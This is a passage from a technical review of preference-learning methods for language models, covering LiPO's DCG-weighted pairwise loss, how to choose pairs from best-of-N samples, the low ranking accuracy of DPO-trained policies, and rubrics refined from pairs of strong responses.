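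Collecting more comparisons does not guarantee a good choice of response. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible responses in which choosing the highest-scored one has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are. A pessimistic method lowers the scores of responses that the comparisons cover poorly, and its regret shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of comparisons.

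### Giving the top pairs more weight

NDCG gives the top of the list more weight, but gradient descent cannot optimize it directly. A small change in a score has no effect on NDCG until two responses swap places, and then NDCG jumps. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *LiPO*, avoid this with a method from search-engine research. They apply the Bradley-Terry loss to each pair and multiply it by the amount that swapping the two responses would change the DCG:

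$$\Delta_{ij} = \big|2^{\psi_i} - 2^{\psi_j}\big| \cdot \left|\frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_i)} - \frac{1}{\log(1+\tau_j)}\right|$$

Here $\psi_i$ is a quality label between 0 and 1, and $\tau_i$ is the response's position in the ranking that the policy currently implies. When the first factor is the same, the pair in positions 1 and 2 gets 5.3 times as much weight as the pair in positions 3 and 4. The weight also depends on the size of the quality gap. Labels of 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 give the same order as labels of 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, but the top pair gets 58 times as much weight in the first list.

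Liu and colleagues tested this on a policy with 770 million parameters, using eight responses per prompt. A reward model compared every pair, and each response's label was its average chance of winning. The table shows how often another language model, PaLM 2, preferred the trained policy's response to a reference text. The margins of error are about one percentage point.

| Loss | Summarizing Reddit posts | Helpful dialogue |
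|---|---|---|
| Softmax with graded labels | 58.6% | 28.9% |
| Full ranking | 67.1% | 43.3% |
| All pairs, equal weights | 67.1% | 44.8% |
| All pairs, DCG weights | 68.3% | 47.9% |

The DCG weights helped, while the full-ranking loss did no better than equally weighted pairs. Human raters also compared policies trained in these three ways, and chose the one trained with DCG weights 40% of the time on summaries, against 19% for equal weights and 16% for the full ranking. On dialogue the figures were 27%, 20% and 20%. With an 11-billion-parameter policy, DCG weights led equal weights by 1.4 points on summaries and 1.0 on dialogue, as judged by PaLM 2.

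Emphasizing the top responses accounts for only part of this benefit, because the DCG weights also use the sizes of the quality gaps between responses. Results were worse when the researchers removed either part of the formula. When they trained on human rankings of three responses, which don't record the size of the gaps, the lead over equal weights was 1.6 points, or two or three of the 155 test prompts.

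LiPO did not test the best-response loss, so its weak softmax result is not evidence against training on the best response. The softmax loss divides the weight among all eight responses in proportion to their labels, so the best one gets at most about 23% and an average one gets 12.5%.

Tang and Feng tested losses for single-best and top-$k$ choices on three policies of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and report consistent gains over pairwise methods. They highlight a version based on the Mallows model, in which a ranking becomes less likely the further it is from a central ranking. For single-best feedback, its loss roughly counts the responses that outscore the labelled winner. Each response can add only a limited amount, so a mislabelled winner does less damage than under the Plackett-Luce model.

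Other researchers replace NDCG with a smooth approximation. *Permutative Preference Alignment from Listwise Ranking of Human Judgments* (2024) uses an existing approximation called NeuralNDCG, while *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* (2024) simulates the sorting step with a differentiable network. *Language Chain in Alignment* (2026) still uses the DCG weights, applying them to responses in several languages.

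Some reward models from 2026 learn from whole rankings without giving extra weight to the top. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) fits a Plackett-Luce model with rubric judgements as features. On responses from Gemma and Qwen models, the fitted model agreed with existing neural reward models about as closely as they agreed with one another. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) trains reward models on rankings of behaviour in simulated control tasks.

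Full rankings can also force an order where there is none. *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (2026) used a reward model to rank 3,854 lists of five responses. The best and worst responses usually had very different scores, with a median gap of 17.9, but 11.5% of the lists contained an exact tie. Low-precision arithmetic made such ties more common. The paper filtered out the lists with ties to keep the ranks clearly separated.

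### Choosing one pair from each list

DPO datasets often keep only one pair per prompt. The chosen response is usually the best of $N$, and the rejected one is either the worst or picked at random from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns from such pairs.

They start with a simplified version in which the rejected response comes from a separate draw. If the policy rarely repeats a response, and $u$ is a response's quantile by true reward, their theorems give the following scores, up to a constant:

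$$\hat r_{\text{random}} = (N-1)\log u, \qquad \hat r_{\text{worst}} = (N-1)\log\frac{u}{1-u}$$

Both put the responses in the right order, even though labellers never rank the middle of the list. But the gaps between scores differ greatly. For $N = 5$ they are:

| Quantiles of the two responses | Best against random | Best against worst |
|---|---|---|
| 99% and 90% | 0.4 | 9.6 |
| 90% and 50% | 2.4 | 8.8 |
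| 10% and 1% | 9.2 | 9.6 |

Pairing the best response with a random one hardly separates excellent responses from good ones, because a response at the 90% quantile is also often the best of five. Always choosing the best response therefore doesn't ensure that a reward model learns to recognise it. Pairing the best with the worst appears to solve this only if data is unlimited. A response at the 99% quantile is the worst of five only if the other four are all better, which happens once in 100 million lists, so no real dataset could establish the reward gap of 9.6 between the 90% and 99% quantiles.

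In practice, both responses come from the same list and the chosen one is always better. The labels then have no noise, so the loss alone doesn't limit the gaps. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the reward model's scores are bounded, its gaps still approach those of the simplified version as $N$ grows.

When the best of $N$ responses is paired with the worst, a larger $N$ makes each pair easier to learn from but leaves fewer responses of middling quality in the dataset. The middle half of the quality range supplies 24% of the responses for $N = 5$, but only 0.3% for $N = 20$. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a larger $N$ when labels are scarce and a smaller one when generating responses is the bottleneck. They also suggest generating more responses that fall between any two that need to be told apart, since this widens the learned gap between them.

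In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested ways of choosing response pairs for DPO. They drew up to 200 responses per prompt from each of four models and scored them with ArmoRM. As the number of samples grew, pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one did not reliably improve the policy and often made it worse.

They then picked responses at seven points in each prompt's score distribution: the highest, the lowest, the mean, and one and two standard deviations on either side of the mean. Training each of the four models separately on each of the 21 possible pairings produced 84 policies. They measured each policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares responses with those of a reference model.

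Pairing a response two standard deviations above the mean with one two standard deviations below usually worked best. It gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct a win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than pairing the best response with the worst. Pairing two good responses, at two and one standard deviations above the mean, gave only 34.6%. When the rejected response was suitable, raising the quality of the chosen one kept improving the policy. These results support using an excellent response as the chosen one, but not comparing it only with other good responses.

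The training losses may explain why pairs with very close or very distant scores fail. When the policy trained on the highest-scored response and one two standard deviations above the mean, the loss hardly fell, probably because the policy couldn't learn the difference. The loss was lowest when the pair was the best and worst responses, but the resulting policies were not the best, so the researchers suspect overfitting.

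Their practical rule is to use the best of all the samples as the chosen response and the worst of five random samples as the rejected one. They describe the worst of five as a proxy for the point two standard deviations below the mean, but for normally distributed scores it averages only about 1.2 standard deviations below. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Its first row comes from an earlier paper on SimPO, a variant of DPO.

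| Pair | Samples per prompt | AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for length | AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | 5 | 48.2% | 47.5% | 35.2% |
| Best and worst | 400 | 42.0% | 42.0% | 34.5% |
| Best of all and worst of five | 400 | 49.1% | 50.2% | 37.3% |

The rule clearly beats the usual method when both use 400 samples. Compared with the usual method at five samples, the rule at 400 scores one to three points higher but uses 80 times as many responses.

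### Policies that rank badly but still improve

A policy implicitly ranks responses by how likely it is to produce them. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi et al., 2024) measured how often a policy gives the preferred response in a pair a higher probability than the other. For most preference-trained models, including versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Zephyr, this ranking accuracy was below 60% on common datasets.

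On one dataset, four such models had accuracies of 40% to 42%. Preferred responses are usually longer, and longer texts tend to have lower probabilities. Adjusting for length raised the accuracy to 53% or 54%, barely better than guessing. The KL penalty explains only part of the low accuracy. Chen and colleagues calculated how accurate a model would be if it perfectly optimized the same objective, over a range of penalties, and the median was above 90% in most cases.

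DPO rarely corrects pairs that the starting policy ranks in the wrong order. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's preference data and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. At the point of lowest validation loss, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that were initially in the wrong order. It mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

DPO's loss on a pair of responses can fall by more than half while the model still gives the rejected response the higher probability, because the loss measures change from the starting policy. Suppose the starting policy's log-probability is higher for the rejected response by $c$. Chen and colleagues prove that the order becomes correct only when the loss on that pair falls to $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$. Training starts at a loss of 0.69. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss has to reach 0.31 if $c$ is 10, and 0.007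 if $c$ is 50. A response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens, so long responses can easily differ by this much.

Poor ranking did not prevent the policy from improving. Early in training, its win rate and ranking accuracy rose together. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising and the loss on test data kept falling, but the win rate fell. Chen and colleagues speculate that pushing the margins too far damages abilities the model learned in pre-training.

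This result weakens one argument for listwise training. *Optimizing Preference Alignment with Differentiable NDCG Ranking* cites ranking accuracies below 60% as a reason to train policies to rank better. But a policy is meant to write good responses, and it can get better at this without correctly ranking two existing texts that it would almost never write. A reward model has to rank the responses it scores, so poor ranking is still a flaw in a reward model.

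### Rubrics from pairs of great responses

In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues also tested their theory that accuracy among the best responses matters most. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing any responses. The researchers then showed it two responses and asked it to turn the differences between them into new or sharper criteria. In one medical example, two great responses tied until the model added a criterion requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

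The "good" pairs came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the "great" pairs from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of several rounds of refinement, the researchers scored all the candidates with the current rubric and compared the top two. The most diverse set had 16 responses per prompt from a range of strong models.

They used each set of rubrics to train Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. GPT-4.1 then compared the trained policies with Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model. The last two columns show how often the rubrics matched GPT-4.1's choice between two responses from the stronger model or two from the weaker one, counting ties as errors.

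| Rubrics refined with | Win rate, general prompts | Win rate, health | Agreement, stronger responses | Agreement, weaker responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No responses | 31.3% | 21.7% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 33.5% | 22.4% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 36.8% | 26.5% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 38.7% | 31.4% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 39.7% | 34.4% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

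Comparing one good pair with one great pair gives the clearest support for the theory. The great pair improved agreement on stronger responses, slightly reduced it on weaker ones, and produced a better policy. In longer training runs on health and finance prompts, policies trained with the initial or single-pair rubrics peaked early and then declined, while those trained with the most diverse rubrics kept performing well for much longer.

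However, greater diversity raised the win rate while agreement on stronger responses fell slightly and agreement on weaker ones rose. With 1,000 prompts, differences in agreement of about one point could be due to chance. Either way, they don't show that accuracy at the top caused the higher win rate.

Great responses also contain better material for a rubric, whatever they are compared with. Fine-tuning the same model on Gemini 2.5 Pro's responses produced a 35.9% win rate on general prompts, almost as high as rubrics from one great pair. On health prompts, its win rate was 25.8%, well below the 34.4% from the most diverse rubrics, so imitation does not explain the whole gain.

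### The cost of dropping low-ranked responses

Training a reward model to identify the best response is different from removing bad responses from its data. If the model scores A, B and C from the earlier list at 3, 2 and 1 but gives D, the worst response, a 5, the best-response loss is 2.19 and training pushes D's score down sharply. If the developer had kept only A and B, the loss would be 0.31 and training on this list would not correct D's score. A policy trained against that reward model could then learn to produce responses like D.

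Imitating the best response directly avoids this problem because it needs no scores for the others. *Learning from Saturated Data* (2026) compared fine-tuning on the response a judge picked as best with RRHF, which adds a ranking loss over the other responses. On hard arithmetic problems, the ranking loss raised the single-attempt success rate by at most 1.1% and the chance of at least one success in eight attempts by at most 1.5%. The paper leaves open whether a better judge would make the ranking more useful.

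Ignoring poor responses can also make a policy less reliable. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) derives a reinforcement learning objective for policies intended for use with best-of-n sampling. The objective gives almost no weight to lower-ranked responses, since only the best of the n samples counts. This encourages the policy to produce rare, excellent responses even if its average quality falls. Such a policy suits a system that can draw many samples and choose among them with an accurate reward model, but a user who gets a single sample would receive a worse response on average.
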